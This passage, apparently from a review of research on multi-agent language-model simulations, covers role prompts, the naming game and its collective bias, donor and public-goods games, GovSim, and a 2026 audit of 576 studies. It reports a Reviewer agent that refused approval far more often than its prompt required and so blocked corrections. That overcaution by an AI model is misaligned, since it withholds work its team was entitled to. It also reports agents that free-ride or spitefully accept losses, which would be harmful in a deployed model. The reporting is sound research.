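Repeating the experiment with other models shows how much the effect of the same prompt depends on a model's training. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents succeeded in 60% of games with the plain prompt and 71% with the full one. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 11% to 5.5%. Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, reasoned in endless loops about what the other agents might be doing until Riedl added a line telling it to repeat its last guess when in doubt.

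### What role prompts change

Commercial teams of agents usually get their division of labour directly from the prompt. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, examined a common arrangement for solving mathematics problems, in which a Planner breaks the problem down, an Executor solves it and a Reviewer checks the answer. One model played all three parts. The researchers then replaced all the role instructions with the same prompt for all three agents, telling them that they were solving the problem together and should continue the work.

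A cycle is one pass through the three agents. Without roles, all three agents gave their own final answer in at least 84.6% of first cycles for each of the three models tested, compared with at most 12.0% with roles. Removing the roles therefore usually turned the team into three solvers working one after another. Most of the change came from the Planner, whose role prompt had forbidden it to give a final answer. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of removing roles, because the role-free prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer.

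Deleting the roles left the accuracy of the team's first submitted answer unchanged for two models. For the third, gpt-oss-120b, accuracy was about five percentage points higher without them.

The roles did affect what happened after a wrong answer. Each team could submit an answer only if the last agent in the cycle approved. An evaluator that knew the solution then checked the answer and returned a hint if it was wrong. With gemma-4, the team with roles eventually corrected 22% of its failures, compared with 61% for the team without roles. The Reviewer was holding answers back, refusing approval 75% of the time in later cycles where its prompt allowed it, compared with 4% for the third agent in the role-free team. In a follow-up run, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every cycle, and the share of corrected failures rose from 20% to 61%.

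The Reviewer was prompted to be somewhat cautious, but not this cautious. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent instructed to critique will look for flaws. If so, the role triggered a learned tendency that went beyond its written instructions, as the stories did in the investigation games described earlier. The advantage of frequent submission depends on an evaluator that has the correct answer and does not penalise wrong ones. Where mistakes have serious consequences, a reluctant Reviewer could be useful.

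Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, ran a narrower test. They had GPT-4o-mini write programs that learn to predict a column in a data set, and told it that it was a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer, or gave it no role. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, on a scale up to 100. On a set of Yelp reviews, the score was 41.9 with no role and with each of the four roles. The pattern was the same on the other data sets.

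When the prompt instead set out the steps an expert would follow, the Yelp score rose to 96 without a role and to 100 with one. Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and a perfect score on real reviews is suspicious because a column that reveals the answer would also produce one. Still, the labels gave no benefit on any of the five data sets.

Yang and colleagues show that role instructions change who does what, and Orogat and colleagues show that a job title doesn't make the work better. These findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. In Yang's team, the division of labour nearly vanished while the accuracy of first answers held up, which demonstrates both points. The wording of the instructions also matters, since an agent can obey "Do not state a final answer" by avoiding a specific action, whereas "You are a data scientist" rules out nothing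 that the model would have done anyway when asked to analyse data.

Copies of one model also gain less than people do from dividing work. People who specialise get better with practice, and they often start with different talents. The copies start with the same abilities, and their weights stay the same however long one of them plays the Planner. Training can change this. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), agents with separately trained weights split into cleaners and eaters without any role labels, and in *Avalon-M1* (2026) one model learned from a group-wide reward how to distribute roles among its copies.

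Even identical agents can gain from splitting up when the work is in different places. A Minecraft villager cannot be in the field and down the mine at once, whereas any member of a mathematics team can solve the whole problem alone. Altera's villages may well have benefited from having both farmers and miners, but the specialisation experiments measured the agents' roles and actions, not how much food or ore the villages ended up with.

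## The naming game: conventions among agents paid to agree

The villagers in Project Sid had traits, memories of places and a common goal, so it is hard to tell which piece of text led to which behaviour. The naming game removes almost all of that text. Two players simultaneously pick a name, and both gain if the names match. Since the 1990s researchers have used versions of this game to study how a community can settle on a word without anyone choosing it for them, first with simple programs and later with human volunteers. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses language-model agents as the players.

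### The game and its payoffs

Each group had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each round, the harness drew two agents at random, showed each the same ten letters in a shuffled order, and asked each to pick one. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise both lost 50. An agent's prompt listed its last five rounds, with its own letter, the other player's letter, the payoff and the running score.

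The prompt described a 100-round "partnership game" between Player 1 and Player 2, and agents were not told that they belonged to a group or that their partners kept changing. Each player's objective was to collect as many points as possible, and the agent had to say which letter Player 1 should pick. Agreement across the whole group earned no points.

These payoffs are enough to favour whichever letter is ahead. If a share p of the other agents use a letter, choosing it yields on average:

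100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

When all ten letters are equally common, p is 0.1 and an agent loses 35 points on average whichever letter it picks. On average, an agent breaks even with a letter that a third of the group uses, earns 25 points if half the group uses it and earns 100 if everyone does. The difference in average payoff between two letters is 150 times the difference in their popularity, so the most popular letter is always the best choice, and its advantage grows as more agents adopt it.

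The agents can't see p, only the choices of their last five partners. Suppose that two letters remain, Q and M, and that each agent picks the letter that most of those five partners used. If 60% of choices are Q, about 68% of agents will have a majority of Q in memory and will choose Q. Each time memories fill with new choices, Q's share rises again, to 81% and then to 95%. An even split is therefore unstable, and a small lead that arises by chance can decide the outcome.

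Real agents follow a slightly different rule with much the same effect. When Ashery and colleagues offered Llama-3.1-70B only two letters, it repeated its first letter after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time.

When agents chose from ten letters, groups of all four models settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so by population round 15, with each agent playing once or twice per population round on average. Llama-2-70b, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

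In the supplement to their 2024 preprint, the researchers report that agents sometimes accepted a loss to lower the other player's score. The prompt gives no reason to do this, since both players always receive the same payoff. The behavior probably comes from training text, where most two-player games have a winner and a loser.

### A preference that single agents lack

Agents earn the same payoff whichever letter they agree on, so the payoffs can explain why they agree but not which letter they choose. Some letters won far more often than others, though by chance alone each would have won about equally often. The favourites differed between models.

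One possible reason is that the model prefers a letter before it has played. This happened with the full alphabet, where agents with empty memories overwhelmingly picked A and the groups settled on A. To look for a subtler cause, Ashery and colleagues used Q and M, a pair between which single agents seemed neutral. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, picked M first in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, yet all 40 groups of Llama-3.1 agents settled on M.

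The researchers call this *collective bias*, a preference that appears in the group's outcomes but not in an agent's first choice. They traced it to how agents respond to their memories. An agent that had played M and then Q, and had failed to match both times, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents form these memories only through play, so a test of an agent's first choice cannot detect the difference.

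Single Llama-3-70B agents leaned slightly towards Q, choosing it 2,565 times out of 5,000, but all 40 groups settled on M. This counts against the objection that an undetected first-choice preference of less than one percentage point might grow in a group. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups split 26 to 14, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

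This tendency can arise from pre-training alone. Ashery and colleagues repeated the memory test on a version of Llama-3.1-70B that had only been pre-trained, using two random strings of characters as names. The model chose between them almost evenly at first, but after one round it favoured one of them 63% of the time. Fine-tuning may still change the size or direction of the bias.

Listing the names in the same order for every agent can create false agreement. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game on open-weight models. When every agent saw the names in the same order, groups agreed quickly because the agents already favoured the same names. When each agent had its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Ashery and colleagues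 had shuffled the list for every agent in every round, so their result does not have this flaw.

### How many holdouts can change the name

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group keeps its convention. They started each group with memories that contained only one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The table shows the smallest number of these committed agents that changed the whole group's choice, and the earlier results for groups that started with empty memories.

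| Model | Groups settling on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama-3.1 groups that began with Q moved to M without any committed agents. Overturning M in the Llama-2 groups required at least half the agents to be committed. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

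A committed minority can overturn a convention, even though matching the majority earns more points, because each agent remembers only five partners. If 20% of agents always play M and the rest play Q, then Q earns 70 points on average and M loses 20. But about 6% of agents will happen to have met at least three partners who played M. Under the simple majority rule above, those agents switch to M, which makes M more common in other agents' memories. In a large group that follows this rule, M stalls at about a fifth of all choices if 15% of agents are committed to it, but eventually takes over if 20% are.

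The rule treats both letters alike, so it cannot explain why M was harder to overturn than Q in three of the four models. That difference comes from the models' uneven responses to the two letters. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Llama-3-70B agents had a memory of three rounds instead of five, and their test had three runs instead of ten.

### Did the models already know the game?

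Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections, one of which concerns the simulation's code. In the classic naming game, two players who match keep the matching name and discard all their others. Barrie and Törnberg found this pruning rule in the code and argued that, because it makes later matches on the same name more likely, it is trivial that the agents keep choosing that name.

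Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that the models were probably trained on text about such games. An agent that recognises a coordination game may reproduce what players in the literature do, and its choices would look the same as if the group had worked out a convention for itself. Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's rules to 14 models and asked each one, ten times, whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the game would settle on one option.

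In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the game. They add that agreement within a pair doesn't guarantee agreement in the group. For example, if one pair settles on Q and another on M, and all four agents keep using their letters, the group never agrees.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) kept the pruning rule but removed the payoffs and the goal. The model only answered yes or no when asked whether to add a word to its list. After a yes, the program deleted every other word from both agents' lists. Groups of 150 agents still usually ended with a single word, although one model did not reach agreement when its answers were least random. So with pruning, a group can agree even when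 its agents have no prompted reason to. But pruning isn't necessary. In a later study by members of the original team, described below, agents remembered their last five rounds instead of pruning, and almost all groups still agreed.

The main objection is that the models may be reproducing what they have read about conventions spreading through populations. Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether Player 1 faced a single opponent or a whole population, and every model answered that there was a single opponent. A model that treats the game as two-player is unlikely to be reproducing what it has read about populations. Ashery and colleagues also point out that a memorised script in which groups settle on a name and keep it cannot explain why committed agents overturn conventions, or why Llama-3.1 groups abandon Q unprompted.

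These arguments count against the idea that the models replay a known ending, but they are weaker against the more modest objection that training taught the models to repeat what succeeds and to copy the other player after a failure. That habit would produce agreement in a randomly mixed group. It would also let committed agents win, because agents that keep failing to match them would copy them. In Barrie and Törnberg's interviews, the models described at least half of this rule, but the interviews can't show that the models use it during play, since a model may describe a strategy without following it.

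I think each side is partly right. Each agent's rule very probably comes from training, and the agents did not invent it together. The agreement on a particular letter is still emergent in the sense used here, because it arose through the agents' encounters and no prompt named that letter. Neither the literature on coordination games nor the prompt contains a reason for Llama-3 groups to prefer M.

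### Three tests for a norm

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for whether a convention, such as a shared letter, is also a norm. The tests rely only on behaviour, so they apply equally to people, animals and programs.

The test for *regularity* is whether the agents' behaviour becomes more alike. In the naming game it clearly does.

The test for *social maintenance* is to remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and see whether the regularity disappears. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at one waterhole, but they would do so even if no animal reacted to the others, so this is not a norm. Social maintenance requires that agents can affect one another, act as if something is at stake for them, and can change what is at stake for the others. Anagnou and Salge judge that the naming game meets these conditions, because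 each agent's choice raises or lowers the other's score.

This judgement is based on the rules of the game. Ashery and colleagues did not run the removal test, which would mean taking a group that had settled on Q, deleting the points from the prompts and seeing whether the agents kept playing Q. The groups without payoffs in De Nobili and colleagues' experiment suggest that agreement might survive, though their prompt and rules were different. It is also unclear whether a mismatch counts as a punishment, because the harness takes 50 points from both players, so the agent that follows the convention loses as much as the one that breaks it.

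The test for *more than one possible outcome* is to run the same system many times and see whether different groups settle on different behaviour. It excludes cases where social pressure always leads to the same outcome. Anagnou and Salge's example is high-frequency trading, where firms keep getting faster because their rivals do, and all end up near the limit of current technology. By contrast, countries can drive on the left or on the right. With ten letters, groups settled on different ones in different runs, so Anagnou and Salge conclude that the naming game passes, though weakly because of the collective bias. With only Q and M, the two Llama-3 models would fail, since all 40 groups of each settled on M.

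Even where the game passes all three tests, Anagnou and Salge think it leaves an important question open. The researchers set the stakes by writing in the prompt that matches earn points and mismatches lose them, and theorists already knew that such payoffs produce conventions. A firm that pays staff a bonus for using the same calendar app learns that they respond to bonuses, but not whether they would have standardised anything without one. Similarly, the experiment shows that language-model agents can sustain a norm when a prompt gives them a reason to, but doesn't show which norms they would form on their own.

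### How group size settles the outcome

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied how the outcome depends on the number of agents. The experiments kept the payoffs and the five-round memory but offered only two words at a time, using eleven pairs such as "her" and "his". The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, which the paper calls Qwen.

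Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a lookup table. With two words, a round can go four ways, because each player can pick either word. A memory of up to five rounds can therefore be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. Each simulated agent looked up its current memory in the table and picked a word with the recorded probabilities. The results agreed closely with those from live models.

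In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent, for example, leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The group's preference also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models behaved almost identically when choosing between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his".

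As groups grew, the favoured word won more often. These are the results for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African":

| Number of agents | Share of agreeing groups that chose "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was as low as two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A few large Llama groups never agreed.

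A weighted coin shows roughly why group size matters. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, heads will be the majority in about 57% of sets of three tosses, 84% of sets of 101, and 99.9% of sets of 1,001. Similarly, in a small group of agents, a few chance matches can put the less favoured word into most agents' memories before the model's bias has had much effect. In a large group, such accidents mostly cancel out.

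Flint and colleagues describe an infinitely large group with an equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The first term counts agents that leave this state when they play another round. The sum counts those that enter it. Agents in states i and j meet with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first ends up in state k. The equation is deterministic and every group starts with empty memories, so a group can follow only one path for a given model and pair of words.

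The same convention can therefore be arbitrary in a small group and predetermined in a large one. Among groups of ten GPT-4o agents, about 28% of those that agree settle on "White", and we can't predict which groups will do so from the prompt and the model. Groups of 1,000 all choose "African", which anyone with the lookup table could predict. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but in the larger groups chance has less influence relative to the tendencies the model learned in training. Anagnou and Salge conclude that above the threshold the convention is no longer a norm by their definition, because it fails their test that more than one outcome must be possible.

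In some cases the less favoured word is also stable. A large group would keep it if every agent started with that word in memory, but a group that starts with empty memories never settles on it. Someone who can choose the agents' starting memories could therefore establish a convention that the group would not have reached by itself.

Flint and colleagues can't say how much of the bias comes from pre-training, from later training or from the wording of the prompt. Their main simulations cover only groups in which all agents run the same model and any two can meet. In a smaller test, agents also exchanged short reasons for their choices, and the favoured word still won more often as the groups grew.

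## The donor game: strategies handed down as text

In the naming game, a match rewards both players, so no agent gains by failing to cooperate. In the donor game, one agent gives up units and another receives twice as many, with no guarantee that anyone will later give to the donor. This is a social dilemma because all agents end up with more if everyone gives, but each agent keeps more by giving nothing. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of agents play the game for ten generations. Newcomers read advice from agents that had done well earlier.

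### One round and one generation

Twelve agents, all running the same model, start with 10 units each. In every round the harness splits them into pairs and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The roles swap in the next round. The system prompt gives each agent the goal to "maximize the number of units you have after the final round" and adds that the best-performing half will survive to the next generation. The game lasts twelve rounds, but the prompt leaves this out.

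Before play starts, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence. Whenever the agent has to donate, the harness puts that sentence into the prompt along with a record of earlier donations. The record shows what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and what share that partner's own partner had given one round earlier.

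Suppose a donor with 74 units meets a recipient with 56 and gives 30. The donor keeps 44, the recipient now has 56 + 60 = 116, and the pair's total has risen from 130 to 160. The donor recovers its 30 units only if the next donor sees the gift in the record and gives at least 15 units more because of it. Researchers call this *indirect reciprocity*, helping one agent so that a different one will help you.

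Vallinder and Hughes wanted no two agents to meet twice, so that nobody could return a favour directly. With twelve rounds and only eleven possible partners for each agent, some pairs had to meet again. But the prompt doesn't list the donor's own past meetings, so the agents had little chance to repay one another.

If nobody ever gives, all twelve agents finish with 10 units. If everyone always gives half, they finish with about 394 on average, and if everyone always gives everything, they finish with 30,720. If one agent never gives and the other eleven always give half, regardless of the record, then with random pairings the free rider finishes with about 490 units on average and the others with about 215.

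The harness then ranks the agents by their final units, averaged over two plays of the game so that each agent is a recipient in the last round once. It removes the bottom six and creates six newcomers, whose prompt contains the survivors' sentences and scores, with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." In the example, the free rider's sentence would have the highest score. If everyone adopted it, the next generation would finish with 10 units each. Generosity can last only if the strategies use the record to give less to agents that gave little.

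### Three models with the same goal

Vallinder and Hughes ran five groups with each of three models. Average final units rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. Several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then dropped sharply. In a second version of the game, donors could also punish a recipient by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

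| Model | Change in share donated per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment | Final units when punishment was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | Higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | Much lower |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

The strategies show the same drift. One Claude agent in the first generation opened by giving 40%. One in the tenth opened with 62%, then weighted the three donations in the record by 76%, 19% and 5%, and gave less to anyone who had given under 24%. The GPT-4o examples from the same generations opened with 20% and 6%. The later Claude strategy also called for larger donations in the last 14% of rounds, but this had no effect because agents never learn how many rounds remain. A clause like this can survive for generations if the rest of the strategy earns a high score.

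Results varied widely between runs, which the averages obscure. Two of the five Claude groups never became generous. Their agents gave 44% and 47% on average in the first generation, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the groups that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that when initial generosity is below some threshold, a group's agents end up giving little to one another. Five runs are too few to establish this, but it would make sense, since newcomers start from whatever the first survivors wrote.

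Claude groups did better when punishment was possible, but they used it only a handful of times in thousands of encounters, so the fines themselves can hardly explain the gain. Mentioning punishment in the prompt may have been enough to change what agents gave, or the difference may be partly luck, given how much the runs varied. Gemini agents punished about one recipient in seven and made their groups poorer.

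Newer models have replaced all three, and the closest follow-ups use other games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed in simulated groups of twelve where successful types spread. The cooperative type took over most often with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, in up to 70% of runs that started with equal numbers of each type. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had come last in the donor game.

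A developer's earlier models are a poor guide to how much its next model will cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

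Selection can also work against generosity. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who copied the model and the attitude (selfish or collective) of higher-earning users. When the games had 64 players instead of four, selfish strategies came to dominate and the groups ended up poor. Players saw only how many had cooperated in the last round, so their strategies could not single out free riders, which the donor game's record makes possible.

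### Learned by the population, prompted in the agent

Later agents gave and earned more as a result of what had happened to earlier ones, so the population had learned something, even though the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the same in the tenth generation as in the first. The learning was stored in the strategy text that each agent received in its prompt. An agent created without the survivors' advice would presumably play like one from the first generation.

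A strategy handed down as text differs from a persona such as Isabella's in Smallville because it was written by models rather than a researcher. Scores determined which sentences newcomers would read. The procedure resembles reinforcement learning, except that it changes text instead of weights, so people can read and delete the result. Objects in the simulated world TerraLingua can similarly outlive the agents that made them and affect later agents.

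But the model's training also affects what gets passed on, because the model rewrites the advice. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous. If this happened regularly, donations would rise or fall over ten generations even if survival did not depend on success. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that a small learned tendency, applied at each rewriting, produced what looked like cultural evolution.

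Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, made the missing comparison in a different task. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts. They earned 100 units per answer. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged them one unit per token they wrote and had no fine for mistakes. The harness replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, and the model wrote their prompts by rewriting prompts from the five most profitable agents. Neutral runs had no money, and the harness randomly chose which agents to remove and which prompts to rewrite.

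| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents got no feedback and never learned that they were in a market, so they couldn't have been pursuing its payoffs. Selection alone produced agents that wrote little and were usually wrong. Nothing rewarded wrong answers, but short answers leave less room for working, so accuracy fell along with length. In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, all the final prompts descended from a single founder.

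In the neutral runs, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection, about half the rise under fines. With only ten runs, this change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Selection still mattered, since final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from that in the neutral runs. A donor game in which the harness picked survivors at random would show how much of Claude's growing generosity came from rewriting.

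### A lake and a common fund

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource that grows back. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the fish last indefinitely. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. The next month 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

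Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage neither greed nor restraint. Most of their fifteen models failed to sustain the resource, and several emptied it in the first month of every run. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs, even though its donor-game groups had grown stingier with each generation, so "selfish" would be a poor summary of the model. When one newcomer was prompted to maximise its own profit regardless of the others, the share of GPT-4o runs that lasted twelve months fell to 33.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not in the comparison.

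GovSim's best-known result concerns the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But the sentence also gave agents the safe amount, which many of them had miscalculated on their own, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the moral idea and how much from the number. In a later reproduction, van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits and that newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

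*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how much agents contribute to a common fund instead of how much they take. Seven agents each received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds and chose how many to contribute. The harness multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The prompt explained the payoffs but stated no goal.

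The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini had the lowest average, and its groups drifted towards giving nothing. One of its agents wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

All the reasoning models in this experiment came from OpenAI, and two of the five configurations ran only once, so the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* is too broad. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 agents choose where to live in a simulated city. Moving to a slightly crowded block could benefit the mover but make the population as a whole worse off. The OpenAI reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini tended to put themselves first, but so did Qwen2.5-7B,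 a conventional model. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the common good even when this left them worse off. How each developer trained its models seems a likelier cause of these differences than reasoning itself.

### Differences in skill or in motive

Anagnou and Salge criticise the donor game, as they do the naming game, because the researchers wrote the stakes into the prompt. But those stakes can't explain why groups of the three models went in different directions, since all three models had the same goal and payoffs. Unless it arose by chance, the difference must come from the weights.

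But weights store skills as well as motives. In a group that rewards givers, an agent that aims only to maximise its own units should give. Claude's agents may therefore have been more generous than GPT-4o's because they were better at predicting what would benefit them later, or more inclined to expect others to return a favour, rather than because they were less selfish.

GovSim provides good evidence that skill matters. Piatti and colleagues tested each model separately on questions about the simulation, such as how much it could safely take. Scores on choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. Even a selfish agent does better over twelve months if the fish survive, so a model that empties the lake in the first month has probably misjudged the consequences.

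In the common fund, skill works in the opposite direction. If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent gets back only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes, so it loses by contributing unless others reward it. Yet one agent running Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model, wrote that a full contribution would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The agent also hoped for rewards from the others, but its claim is wrong about the fund itself, so some of Llama's generosity may have come from bad arithmetic.

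This would explain why reasoning looked harmful in the common fund and helpful in GovSim, where van Erven et al. found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. Careful calculation favours restraint at the lake and free riding in the fund, so we can't conclude from either result alone whether reasoning makes a model more or less selfish.

A better test uses a game that can distinguish a lack of skill from a selfish motive. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, paired the prisoner's dilemma with a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Selfish and generous players should both cooperate, so a player that defects has probably misunderstood the payoffs. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time on average.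 Since these models are the same as or close to those in the donor game, we can't assume that the donor-game agents understood their payoffs either.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the last of 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, when a player can defect without fear of retaliation. Against a partner that had played generously, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expressions. All three models cooperated every time in the harmony game, so they could evidently read a payoff table. That makes their differences in the last round much stronger evidence of different learned motives than the donor game provides. However, the harmony game is an easy test, and a model could pass it and still fail to work out what a final round implies.

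The differences may also depend on the set-up. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with generous partners who had good reputations. But Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to the ninth round of ten and never in the tenth. Affonso's prompts labelled the options only with letters and included no reputations or faces. In *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, recent models consistently defected when they played a dilemma only once, whether or not they reasoned first.

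A prompt that tells a group of agents to "maximize your units" is therefore incomplete. The model has to supply a time horizon, a guess about what the others will do and some weight for their interests, and training can change any of these from one version to the next. The inherited strategies reveal some of this, such as whether an agent will give a stranger 62% or 6% of its units, but not whether it gives out of generosity or because it expects to be repaid.

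## The 2026 audit of 576 studies, and Moltbook: how much people wrote in

In several of the cases so far, a single line in the prompt may have produced part of the result. Altera's villagers kept their jobs, but their prompt told them to keep their current subgoal. Riedl's agents complemented one another best after an instruction to "complement the group". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how common such lines are. It searched four databases for papers published between December 2022 and May 2026 and found 350 suitable ones. These contained 576 separate simulations, and the paper judged each on six principles whose initials spell PIMMUR.

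| Principle | What it requires | Simulations that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, directly or through a shared environment | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt contains only what the simulation needs, without pushing agents towards the result | 46.7% |
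| Unawareness | A model can't tell from the prompt which experiment it is in | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on a comparison with data from people | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations (2.4%) met all six principles. The percentages in the table leave out simulations with missing information, such as unpublished prompts. The researchers suspect that many of those simulations would fail, so they treat the percentages as upper limits.

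Some failures matter only for claims about human society. For example, a simulation fails on Realism if its only benchmark is a mathematical model. Minimal-Control and Unawareness matter more for finding out where an agent's motives come from, because they concern what the researcher wrote and what the model had already learned.

### Two ways to give the answer away

An instruction breaks the Minimal-Control principle if, without it, the simulation would still run but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. For example, a study of rumours has to tell agents to talk to their neighbours, but it doesn't have to tell them to act sceptical.

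The researchers gave six language models the prompts and stated goal of each simulation and asked whether the prompts steered agents towards that goal. They did this because they could not rerun 576 simulations with and without each sentence of the prompts. On average, the models judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the goal. A simulation failed the audit if at least three of the six models objected.

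Only 27.8% of studies of collaboration and division of labour passed. This category has just 22 simulations, and the percentage matches five passes out of 18 simulations with usable prompts. A study that assigns jobs in the prompt can still show how well a team with those jobs performs, but not that the agents would have divided the work by themselves. Studies of how norms, institutions and culture emerge had a higher pass rate, at 60%.

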